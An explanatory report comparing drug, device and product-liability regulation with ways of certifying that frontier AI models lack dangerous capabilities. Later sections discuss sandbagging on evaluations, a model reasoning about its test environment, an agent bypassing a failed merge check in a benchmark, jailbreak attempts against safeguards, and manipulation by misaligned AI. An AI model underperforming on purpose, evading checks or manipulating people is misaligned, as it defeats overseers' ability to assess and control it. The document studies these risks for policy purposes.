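Two equations connect these six quantities, so choosing four determines the other two. In a lymphoma trial with 89 deaths, the team considered a treatment that truly cut the death rate by 20 percent. The trial would have only a 63 percent chance of excluding a 30 percent increase with the usual 95 percent interval. A monitor could instead follow the approach of the diabetes guidance, keep that chance at 90 percent, and calculate the smallest increase the data could exclude. That increase is 59 percent with 89 deaths and 30 percent with 178.

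Even when a law specifies a threshold and a confidence level, how often it blocks a safe product depends on how much evidence the developer can gather and how far the product's true risk is below the threshold.

### What the trials found, and why the FDA changed course

The rule greatly increased what regulators knew. The table uses the event counts the FDA gave for three drugs it was reviewing when the rule began. The upper bounds are rough estimates of what each count could have ruled out if two equal-sized groups had done equally well.

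| Drug | Events in the original trials | Upper bound | Events in the later trial | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.9 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.9 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.5 | 621 | 1.17 |

By 2018 companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance, and none had found an increased risk of the main cardiovascular events. Some drugs reduced the risk. SUSTAIN-6 found a statistically significant reduction, although it was designed only to exclude a ratio of 1.8. medwireNews' *Oral semaglutide falls just short of cardioprotection in event-driven PIONEER 6* (2019) reports that the trial of semaglutide tablets stopped as soon as 122 events had occurred, which limited its power to show a benefit.

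The trials also found harms that the limits did not cover. More patients on saxagliptin than on placebo went to hospital with heart failure, and in the trials of another drug, canagliflozin, more patients on the drug than on placebo had a toe, foot or leg amputated. Heart failure did not count towards the 1.3 limit, so saxagliptin passed. As Rosenstock and colleagues note, the FDA has since required a heart failure warning on every drug in saxagliptin's class. Researchers noticed the problem because the trials were large and long, and a company that had ruled out the specified harm with smaller or shorter trials might have missed it.

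These benefits required trials that enrolled more than 160,000 patients within about a decade, according to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*. Meanwhile, the alarm about rosiglitazone, which had done the most to prompt the rule, faded. The FDA re-examined a large trial of the drug and in 2013 lifted most of its restrictions on it.

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even those with no sign of one. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record a vote of 10 to 9 in favour. Most members wanted to replace the two limits, and many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. A limit of 1.5 would have required 256 events, about twice as many as the old rule required before approval but less than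 half as many as it required in total.

The FDA went further in March 2020 and withdrew the rule. The replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), sets minimum amounts of patient data instead of a limit on risk. A company should collect at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials that include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease and 500 with chronic kidney disease. It may still have to record enough events to exclude a particular risk, but only if earlier evidence raises a concern. The FDA made the change mainly because no trial had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. The agency's website still listed the document as a draft in May 2026.

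The new approach gives less protection against a harm that nobody suspects. Suppose equal numbers of patients take the drug and placebo, and both groups have one event per 100 patient-years. The recommended 4,000 patient-years on the drug would then produce about 80 events across the two groups, enough to exclude a ratio of about 1.55 but not one near 1.3.

Eight clean results are a reasonable argument for relaxing the rule, but a weaker one than they appear. Companies knew from 2008 they would have to run these trials, so some may have abandoned drugs that looked risky, and nobody can count any harmful drugs dropped this way. However, the ordinary trials of muraglitazar had been enough to reveal a doubling of risk, so the rule mattered most for detecting smaller increases.

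### Heart rhythm, high doses and a positive control

Some drugs disturb the heart's electrical recovery between beats and can cause a dangerous rhythm called torsades de pointes. Trials seldom detect this rhythm because it is so rare. Even the drugs that companies withdrew for causing it often did so in fewer than one patient in 10,000. Under the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 30,000 patients without a case to bring the upper confidence bound down to that rate.

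Regulators therefore look for a warning sign, a longer QT interval. The QT interval is the time on a heart tracing from the start of the main pumping chambers' electrical activity to the end of their recovery, usually about 400 milliseconds. In 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted E14, a guideline on drugs' effects on this interval. Under E14, a company must show that the upper bound of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the drug's average effect on the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, is below 10 milliseconds.

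A small study can rule out a small effect on the QT interval, because a drug that affects the interval does so in almost everyone. A study of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, for example, enrolled 50 people. *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015) describes the usual design, the "thorough QT study", which compares the drug's normal dose, a dose well above normal, a placebo and the antibiotic moxifloxacin.

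The high dose is a safety margin for patients who end up with far more of a drug in their blood than the average volunteer, because their liver or kidneys clear it slowly or another medicine interferes. The allergy drug terfenadine had little effect on most people's hearts at its normal dose. When patients took it with certain antifungal drugs or antibiotics, their bodies could not break it down, and some died. Terfenadine left the American market in 1998.

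Suppose a new drug lengthens the QT interval by 3 milliseconds at the normal dose, with an upper bound of 6. It would pass a study that used only that dose, because the upper bound is below the threshold of 10 milliseconds. If the effect is proportional to the drug's concentration, a patient with three times the usual concentration would have an effect of 9 milliseconds. The drug would fail a study at triple the dose, because the upper bound would exceed 10. The company keeps the threshold at 10 milliseconds and tests a higher dose than patients normally take. This is easier to justify than arbitrarily lowering the threshold, because pharmacologists can estimate the highest concentration that patients are likely to reach.

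Moxifloxacin is the positive control, a treatment already known to have the effect being tested. It lengthens the QT interval slightly, and Applied Clinical Trials explains that detecting this effect confirms that the study can detect a change of about 5 milliseconds. If the volunteers' QT intervals lengthen on moxifloxacin but not on the new drug, the study is good evidence that the drug is harmless in this respect. If they do not lengthen on moxifloxacin either, the study has failed and the company has learned nothing about its drug. Without this control, poor equipment or careless measurement would help a company, since a bad study is more likely to find no difference.

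Since 2015 companies have instead been able to record heart tracings in early trials, model how the effect changes with the drug's concentration, and show that the upper bound stays below 10 milliseconds at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. They can omit the positive control if they have tested concentrations far enough above that level, because an effect that mattered to patients would have been much larger, and so easier to see, at those higher concentrations.

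A drug that fails the QT test can still be approved. The company usually has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, and the FDA weighs the risk against the drug's benefits. Regulators can set a strict limit because failing it leads to more investigation. The QT interval is also an imperfect warning sign, since some drugs lengthen it but very rarely cause the dangerous heart rhythm.

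### Clearing a medical device by comparison

American law divides medical devices into three classes by risk. For most devices in the highest class, such as implantable defibrillators, a company needs "premarket approval" and must provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The phrase means something different here than in nuclear law. Under FDA regulations, there is reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks, so a risky implant can meet this test if patients would be worse off without it. The evidence must also show that the device poses no unreasonable risk in its intended use.

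Most medium-risk devices follow a much easier route, named after section 510(k) of the federal drug and device law. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it works differently, the company must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. Most companies do this by comparing designs and running laboratory tests, without a clinical trial.

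In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker part, the Supreme Court said that premarket approval took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours per device, while a 510(k) review took 20. It also agreed with a lower court that the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety".

The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the American government on health, reached the same conclusion in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). When Congress created the system in 1976, it let existing devices stay on the market, and nobody had systematically assessed whether they were safe. A company that proved its device equivalent to one of them had therefore shown only that it was about as safe as a device of unknown safety. The institute concluded that the process could not become a reliable test of safety and recommended replacing it, but did not claim that the devices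 on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA refused to abolish the process and has revised it instead.

Small differences can also accumulate across generations of devices. If each new device is 5 percent riskier than its predicate, too little to notice, the tenth generation is 63 percent riskier than the original. For example, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the DePuy ASR XL hip implant's claim of equivalence through 95 earlier devices. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, when data from Britain showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

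Comparing a new device with its predicate is still useful evidence if the predicate has a long record of safe use and the new device resembles it in the ways that matter. The diabetes trials also relied on comparison, but of patients' outcomes, with an explicit limit on how much worse the new drug could be. SB 1047's route for developers to qualify through lower benchmark scores was closer to the 510(k) process than to those trials. The EU's code of practice also allows comparison with a reference model in some circumstances.

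### Proposals to approve AI models like drugs

Several researchers have proposed that governments approve frontier AI models the way the FDA approves drugs or high-risk devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, made a detailed case for this in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that developers have to prove safety at several approval gates during a model's life. Regulators would examine the evidence directly instead of relying on a company's summary, and industry fees would fund their work.

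The AI Now Institute, an American research organization, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that much of the FDA's influence comes from its power to decide whether a company can sell its product. It also argued that the approval process produces knowledge, because companies must run experiments they would otherwise avoid. The diabetes rule supports this second claim, since the evidence on alogliptin grew from 18 events to 621 after the FDA required more.

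Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They conclude that it would fit frontier AI badly if governments simply copied it, because the product is hard to define, many companies share in making and using it, the harms are deeply uncertain, and a failure may spread beyond the people who use the model. But they expect that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

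A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 borrowed part of the model. As introduced, it would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. A drug company, by contrast, must also persuade the FDA with its results.

### How far the analogy with drugs holds

A drug trial remains informative partly because the product stays the same. A tablet on sale ten years after its trial contains the same active ingredient, and the company needs the FDA's agreement for major changes in how it makes the tablet. AI developers revise their models often, and customers give the models new tools or train them further. Device law offers a partial solution. Since 2022 the manufacturer of an AI-based medical device has been able to submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If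 the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan would suit an AI developer's own updates but would not cover changes made by someone else who had downloaded the model.

Drug companies also test a stated dose for a stated disease, though American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and by one estimate they do so about a fifth of the time. But a patient still needs a doctor to prescribe the drug, whereas anyone can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never considered. The closest equivalent of a dose is the computing power, time and number of attempts that a user can devote to a task. A developer could test its model with far more of these than most users have, as drug companies do with the high dose in a QT study. It would be harder to decide how much is enough, because a determined user's resources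 have no natural limit.

The diabetes trials counted heart attacks and strokes, which are common enough among high-risk patients for a trial to record hundreds. An AI developer can't wait for 122 mass-casualty attacks, or even one, so it has to measure a warning sign instead, as in the QT study. Regulators trust the QT interval because they have seen what happened to patients who took drugs that lengthened it. No comparable record connects a model's score on a biology test to the chance of an attack, so even a precise upper bound on the score is a poor guide to the risk.

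The positive control transfers better. Evaluators could train a model to have a particular ability and hide it, then run their usual tests. If the tests missed the ability, a low score from a new model would be weak evidence that it lacked that ability. An approval system could require this check before it had settled on a numerical threshold.

Researchers can use random assignment to study some questions about AI. Hong and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned novices to work in a laboratory with or without language models. But researchers cannot randomly assign criminals, or compare a world in which a model is available with one in which it isn't. Recruiting a comparison group with no experience of AI will also become harder as more people use it at work and at home.

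The statistics of drug trials assume that nobody is trying to cause the harm, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep trying different requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 300 requests will probably see no failure and could report an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. An attacker who tries 20,000 has an 86 percent chance of at least one success. The tester's estimate is valid for ordinary users but nearly useless for predicting whether the attacker will succeed, and the attacker may also improve with practice.

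Drug regulators face adversaries when they assess opioid painkillers, because some users tamper with the tablets to snort or inject them. Some manufacturers make tablets that are hard to crush or dissolve, and the FDA asks them in its guidance to have laboratories try to defeat the design. Users' responses are still hard to anticipate. Endo reformulated its painkiller Opana ER in 2012 to make it harder to crush and snort. Some users began to inject it instead, which fuelled an HIV outbreak in Indiana. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to take the drug off the market.

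Opioids are also an exception to the premise that a drug's risks fall mainly on the people who take it. Most patients can weigh the chance of a side effect against relief from their own illness, and the FDA makes a similar comparison on their behalf. The victims of an attack with an AI-designed weapon would have received no benefit in exchange for the risk and could not have consented to it. A regulator could still weigh a model's benefits to society against its risks, but it would have to compare everyday gains for millions of users with a small, disputed chance of catastrophe for other people.

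Drug regulators accept that approval is provisional. Trials of a few thousand people miss rare harms, so the FDA collects reports from doctors and patients and can restrict a drug or withdraw it.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can react even faster, by blocking a dangerous use within hours of discovering it. This works for failures that begin small and are noticed early, but not if the first sign of the problem is a catastrophe, or if the developer has published the model's weights and can no longer withdraw them.

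## What product safety law expects a maker to discover

Regulators don't examine most products before they go on sale. A drug company must persuade the FDA before it sells a drug, but a toaster maker generally decides for itself whether its toasters are safe. Safety rules set out what the maker must ensure before sale, and let an authority step in if the product turns out to be dangerous. Liability rules make the maker compensate people its product injures. These rules differ widely in how hard a maker must look for hazards that nobody has noticed yet.

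### The European definition of a safe product

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, governs the safety of consumer products to the extent that more specific EU law does not. Businesses may sell only safe products, meaning those that present no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with their use, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Any remaining risk must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers. A kitchen knife can meet this standard even though it cuts people, because a blunt one would be useless, but a knife whose handle comes off in hot water does not.

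Foreseeable use is wider than intended use. The maker of soap that looks like fruit must consider that a child may bite it. Where relevant, makers must also consider hackers who could make a product unsafe, other items that change how it works, and its ability to learn.

This is close to an exclusion standard with a very low threshold, but the maker judges its own compliance. It must write an internal risk analysis before sale and keep the file for 10 years, but nobody has to approve the analysis. If the product meets official European standards, the law presumes that it is safe from the risks those standards cover. An authority can still act on evidence that the product is dangerous, so a maker cannot safely limit its analysis to the hazards in the standards.

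The regulation fits AI models awkwardly. It defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software, so it is arguable whether the regulation covers a model sold without a device. It also aims to protect consumers, but the victims of an attack planned with a model's help might never have used the model.

### Unreasonable risk and the insulation ban

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 leaves more of the investigation to the regulator. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can set a mandatory standard for a product, or ban it, to address an "unreasonable risk of injury", but it must first gather the evidence. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), a case about swimming-pool slides, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted that phrase as requiring the agency to weigh the likelihood and severity of injuries against the burden its rule would place on makers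 and consumers. This test is much like the Hand formula.

In 1982 the CPSC banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it could release formaldehyde, a gas that irritates the eyes and throat and causes nasal cancer in rats. The agency estimated that living in a treated home added a cancer risk of up to 51 in a million. The industry sued, and the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983).

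The agency needed "substantial evidence" for its finding, and the court rejected both parts of its estimate. Most of the formaldehyde measurements came from homes whose occupants had complained, so they probably overstated typical exposure. The agency based the link between exposure and cancer on an experiment in which 103 of about 240 rats developed nasal tumours after breathing a high concentration. The judges considered a single experiment of that size too small for a precise estimate, and said that 20 more or fewer tumours would have changed the prediction drastically.

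The court's first criticism, about dose, was stronger than its second, about sample size. The rats had breathed roughly 100 times the concentration in a typical treated home, and testing more rats at that dose would not have shown what happens at a much lower one. Even with the number of rats tested, chance would move the tumour count by 20 or more in only about one experiment in 100 if the true rate was 43 percent.

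In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in people. The classification confirmed the hazard but did not establish the size of the risk from insulation. The makers never had to show that the foam was harmless, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission lost in court because its evidence left the question unsettled.

The act also requires makers to do fairly little to find unknown hazards. They must test their products against any applicable mandatory standard. They must also tell the CPSC within 24 hours if they obtain information reasonably suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. But the reporting duty depends on what a company has learned, and the act contains no general duty to search for dangers the standards don't cover.

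### Defective designs in American courts

American courts expect more of a maker once its product has hurt someone. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

The first test works for failures that anyone can judge, such as a car that catches fire while parked. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver's ankles broke when a collision pushed a wheel into the floor of her car. The California Supreme Court held that people do not know from everyday experience how a car's frame should behave in such a crash, so the jury should have used the risk-utility test. Most users know even less about how a language model should respond to an unusual request.

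In many states, the injured person usually also has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, meaning a change that would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted this requirement in its 1998 *Restatement* on product liability. In an AI case, the injured person might have to identify a filter or a change in the training data that would have removed the dangerous ability without making the model much less useful.

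California puts more of the burden of proof on the maker. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), an injured person there has only had to show that the product's design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Under the *Restatement*, a maker is not liable for design risks that were unforeseeable when it sold the product, but the law treats it as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, even if it never ran the tests. The Fifth Circuit had taken a similar view in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), when it held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and expected them to follow the research and test their products.

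Few courts have gone further, although in 1982 New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. Two years later, it confined that ruling to its own facts. American courts have also not settled whether an AI model is a "product". In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims about a chatbot app to proceed.

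### The defence for undiscoverable defects

European product liability law does not depend on fault. Under a 1985 directive, an injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The directive balanced this with the development-risk defence. A maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

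The UK worded the defence more generously in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, making it depend on whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected" to have discovered the defect. The European Commission complained that this replaced an objective test with one based on how a reasonable manufacturer behaves. The European Court of Justice rejected the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), because the act required British judges to follow the directive and the Commission had not shown that they would fail to do so.

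Under the judgment, a maker cannot rely on its own ignorance or on its industry's usual practice, because the test refers to the most advanced knowledge in any field. But the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. According to a case note from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), this condition is only implicit in the directive. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, suggested that a study published only in Chinese in a regional Manchurian journal might not be accessible to a European maker. He also thought that a single scientist's warning could defeat the defence, even if every other expert disagreed.

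Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers known hazards that nobody can detect in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but at first they had no test for it. The English High Court held that the defence covers only unknown hazards, so it did not apply even though nobody could identify the infected bags. In 1999, a Dutch court had accepted the defence for blood carrying HIV that the available tests could not detect.

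### The revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products released after that date, so neither directive covered products released on the day itself. The EU corrected this in May 2026. The new directive expressly covers software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), this includes cloud services, and the law treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The same article reports that the UK's Law Commission proposed a similar change in October 2026.

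The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

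Sweden interprets the directive's presumptions as a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. That reading seems too strong for complex products, because a claimant who cannot show that a defect is likely still loses. The rule mainly lowers the standard of proof.

The development-risk defence still exists but is narrower. It now depends on the state of knowledge both when the maker releases the product and while the product remains within the maker's control, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own computers therefore has to keep up with new research for as long as it offers the model.

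Member states may drop the defence. Jones Day reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Sweden and Germany planned to keep it. Hungary has limited it for medicines, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Finland and Sweden would also let claimants use the presumption for complex products without showing that their difficulties are "excessive".

Many countries are late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. It will let courts order suppliers and regulators, as well as the maker, to disclose evidence (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).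 People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, judges can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

### A dangerous ability that surfaces after release

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January, after testing it with every published method. None gets the model to explain how to make a poison gas at home. In May a man discovers a new way of wording his requests that works, tells nobody, and injures ten people with the gas. In June researchers publish the same method. In August a second attacker uses it. The company runs the model on its own computers but has not yet blocked the method.

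The model had the ability from the start, and the company's elicitation failed to reveal it. The table shows the likely position under each rule, assuming that the rule covers AI models and that the victims can prove the model helped cause their injuries.

| Rule | After the May attack | After the August attack |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Passing the tests does not prove the model safe, but a sound risk analysis would help the company | The company should already have acted, and authorities can order the model off the market |
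| US Consumer Product Safety Act | The company had nothing to report before the attack | It should have reported the problem in June, but the CPSC must justify any ban |
| *Restatement* test for design defects | Not liable, unless reasonable testing would have found the method | Much more exposed, if a reasonable alternative design existed |
| California's risk-utility test | The company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks | The same, with a known danger to justify |
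| EU directive, with the development-risk defence | Liable if the model was defective, unless the company proves that accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect | Liable if the model was defective, because the method was public while the company controlled the model |
| EU directive, without the defence | Liable if the model was defective | Liable if the model was defective |

The May attack is the difficult case under the EU directive. The company would argue that nobody had published the method, and that a criminal's private discovery is even less accessible than a journal in Manchuria. The victims could answer that finding the method took no new science or equipment, only the right words, and that one man working alone had managed it. They could also rely on the hepatitis case. If researchers already knew that models can have dangerous abilities that tests miss, the company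 faced a known hazard it could not locate, like an infected bag of blood.

That argument would make the defence almost useless to AI developers, since the general warning applies to every advanced model. A court might therefore ask for a more specific warning, such as evidence that similar models had revealed the same kind of information under unusual prompts. Tesauro's view would help the victims, because a single published warning of that kind might be enough.

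American courts sometimes treat an attacker's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, especially if the maker could not have foreseen it. Under the EU directive, a third party's actions do not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also caused the damage.

If the company had published the model's weights in January, it could not have blocked the method on copies that other people were running. It might still count as having control because it could offer an update, although nobody would have to install it. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a non-profit laboratory that gave away such a model might owe the victims nothing under the directive.

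### When the harm exceeds what the maker can pay

Some economists and lawyers favour liability over detailed safety rules because a company usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for hazards that no legislator has thought of. That reason weakens when the harm could exceed the company's assets. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article.

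Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected payment is only $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million in expected damages. Liability alone would therefore not give the developer enough reason to pay for the safeguard.

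Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. In the example, those damages would have to cover $990 million of expected harm for which nobody could otherwise collect compensation. If there was an even chance of a smaller accident first, the extra award would be about $2 billion, which the developer could pay. If the chance was one in 20, the award would be about $20 billion, twice what the developer owns. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause a smaller accident first. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, so courts might not allow even the $2 billion award if the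 accident caused only $100 million of harm.

Compulsory insurance or a shared fund could compensate more victims. The EU directive allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when a liable company is insolvent. A&O Shearman reports that the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has asked the government to examine both a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. But insurance makes developers more careful only if safer ones pay lower premiums, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate those premiums.

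The directive would also leave much of the harm from a catastrophe uncompensated, even if the maker could pay for all of it. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot recover for property used exclusively for professional purposes. A power grid owner that lost $500 million of equipment in a cyberattack, the kind of harm SB 1047 covered, would have no claim under the directive.

Liability is therefore a poor substitute for an exclusion standard where the worst outcome could bankrupt the maker. Governments reached a similar view of nuclear power. American plants need a licence, and since 1957 their operators have also had to provide financial cover for accidents, now about $16 billion through a shared scheme. For AI, the EU has leaned towards rules that apply before release. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef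 Grimaud, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a shift from liability to compliance in advance.

The two systems can still reinforce each other. If a law required developers to exclude a particular ability before release and a developer failed to do so, someone harmed by that ability could use the breach to invoke the directive's presumption of a defect, and the developer would then have to prove that its model was not defective.

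## Why the absence of a dangerous capability is hard to certify

A developer that must rule out a dangerous capability will probably argue that its model cannot cause the harm. This inability argument is attractive because it does not rely on safeguards. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it still cannot help after a thief copies its weights and removes every filter. But the developer has to persuade others that no realistic attempt would succeed, and it can observe only a limited number of failed attempts.

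### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the usual form of the argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways in which a user or the model itself could cause the harm if nobody restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for what an attacker would need to do. The developer tries to train the model to do these tasks. If the model still cannot do them, the developer concludes that it could not cause the harm either. That conclusion depends on four premises:

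- The tests cover every realistic route to the harm.
- The model performed as well on the tests as anyone could make it perform.
- A model that fails the tests would also fail at the real task.
- Nothing that happens after the tests will raise the model's ability enough to matter.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If an evaluator is 90 percent sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all four, the evaluator would have to be almost 99 percent sure of each.

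Balesni and colleagues observed in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for applying this kind of argument to cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a version that divides the claim into several "red lines", each a capability the model must not have, with evidence for each. It cautioned that a safety case built this way might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems.

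### Routes the testers did not think of

A test of whether a model can write malicious code covers only one way an attacker could use it to damage a power grid. The attacker might instead use the model to trick an employee into revealing a password. Clymer and colleagues therefore also require testers to be roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the model's users and the model itself. This standard would be hard for a small team with a few weeks to meet, since a popular model has millions of users and may stay in use for years.

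Testers can avoid listing every route if all the routes require the same skill, because a model that lacked that skill would fail by any of them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. It considers three skills that a model might need to manipulate people: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and the ability to work out what others believe and want.

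Showing that a model lacks a particular skill rules out manipulation only if manipulation requires that skill, which is hard to prove. A model might sway someone by reproducing persuasive phrases from its training data, without working out what that person believes. Testing manipulation directly avoids this problem, but realistic tests need human participants, which makes them slower and more expensive.

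### Models that perform below their best

A low score can reflect poor elicitation. The tester may have written bad prompts, left out a useful tool, or allowed too little time. The model may also have refused to try. A refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

A model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a greater concern if the model can recognize a test. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw "substantial situational awareness" when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model reasoned about the test environment (METR, 2026). This makes the model's behaviour in tests a weaker guide to its behaviour elsewhere, though it does not show that the model held back.

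Clymer and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on the proxy tasks, for example with human demonstrations. If the model still fails, bad prompting becomes a less likely explanation. The developer then has to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities of this kind.

A positive control, like the antibiotic that drug companies use in heart rhythm studies, can show whether a test works. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents that write software, pairs each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless "capability twin". In one risky task, a failed automatic check blocks the agent from merging code. In the twin, the check has passed and the agent may merge the code. If the agent cannot do so even then, its failure to bypass the check in the risky task is not evidence of caution. The benchmark's main safety score therefore uses only the risky tasks whose twins the agent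 completed in all four runs.

Before testers conclude that a model cannot carry out a dangerous procedure, they can check whether it succeeds at a harmless one that requires the same tools and a similar number of steps. If it fails both, something may be wrong with the test set-up. Success on the harmless task doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a model could deliberately underperform only on the dangerous one.

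A second team that works independently can also reduce the risk of poor elicitation. If each team has a 20 percent chance of missing an ability, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. But if they use the same prompts and tools, they will tend to miss the same abilities, and the chance that both miss one could stay close to 20 percent.

### Proxy tasks and the real thing

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, so testers have to use proxies. A proxy best supports an inability argument if it is easier than the real task, because failing it then implies failing the real task. For example, someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel. Passing an easier test does not show whether the real task is possible.

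An easy proxy is useful for weak models but not for models strong enough to pass it. The developer must then find a harder proxy, but if it is harder than the real task in some respect, a model could fail it and still be dangerous. Easy tests also can't distinguish between strong models, because two models that complete every task get the same score even if one is far more capable.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that proxies don't always predict what happens in real decisions, especially when people and AI work together. It proposes a published scale of similarity between tasks. Researchers would show that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25 percent of the variation in new data, before applying its results to less similar ones. This would be better than guesswork, but a proxy that barely met this standard would leave nearly three quarters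 of the variation unexplained, and researchers would still have no real results to check it against for the most dangerous tasks.

### Abilities that arrive after the tests

Hong and colleagues' biology trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models, shows how quickly a negative result can become outdated. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight-week trial, and the participants with AI could use them. Hong and colleagues report that newer tools such as Biomni Lab, which have specialized training on genomic data and laboratory protocols, significantly reduce the kind of DNA sequence errors those models made.

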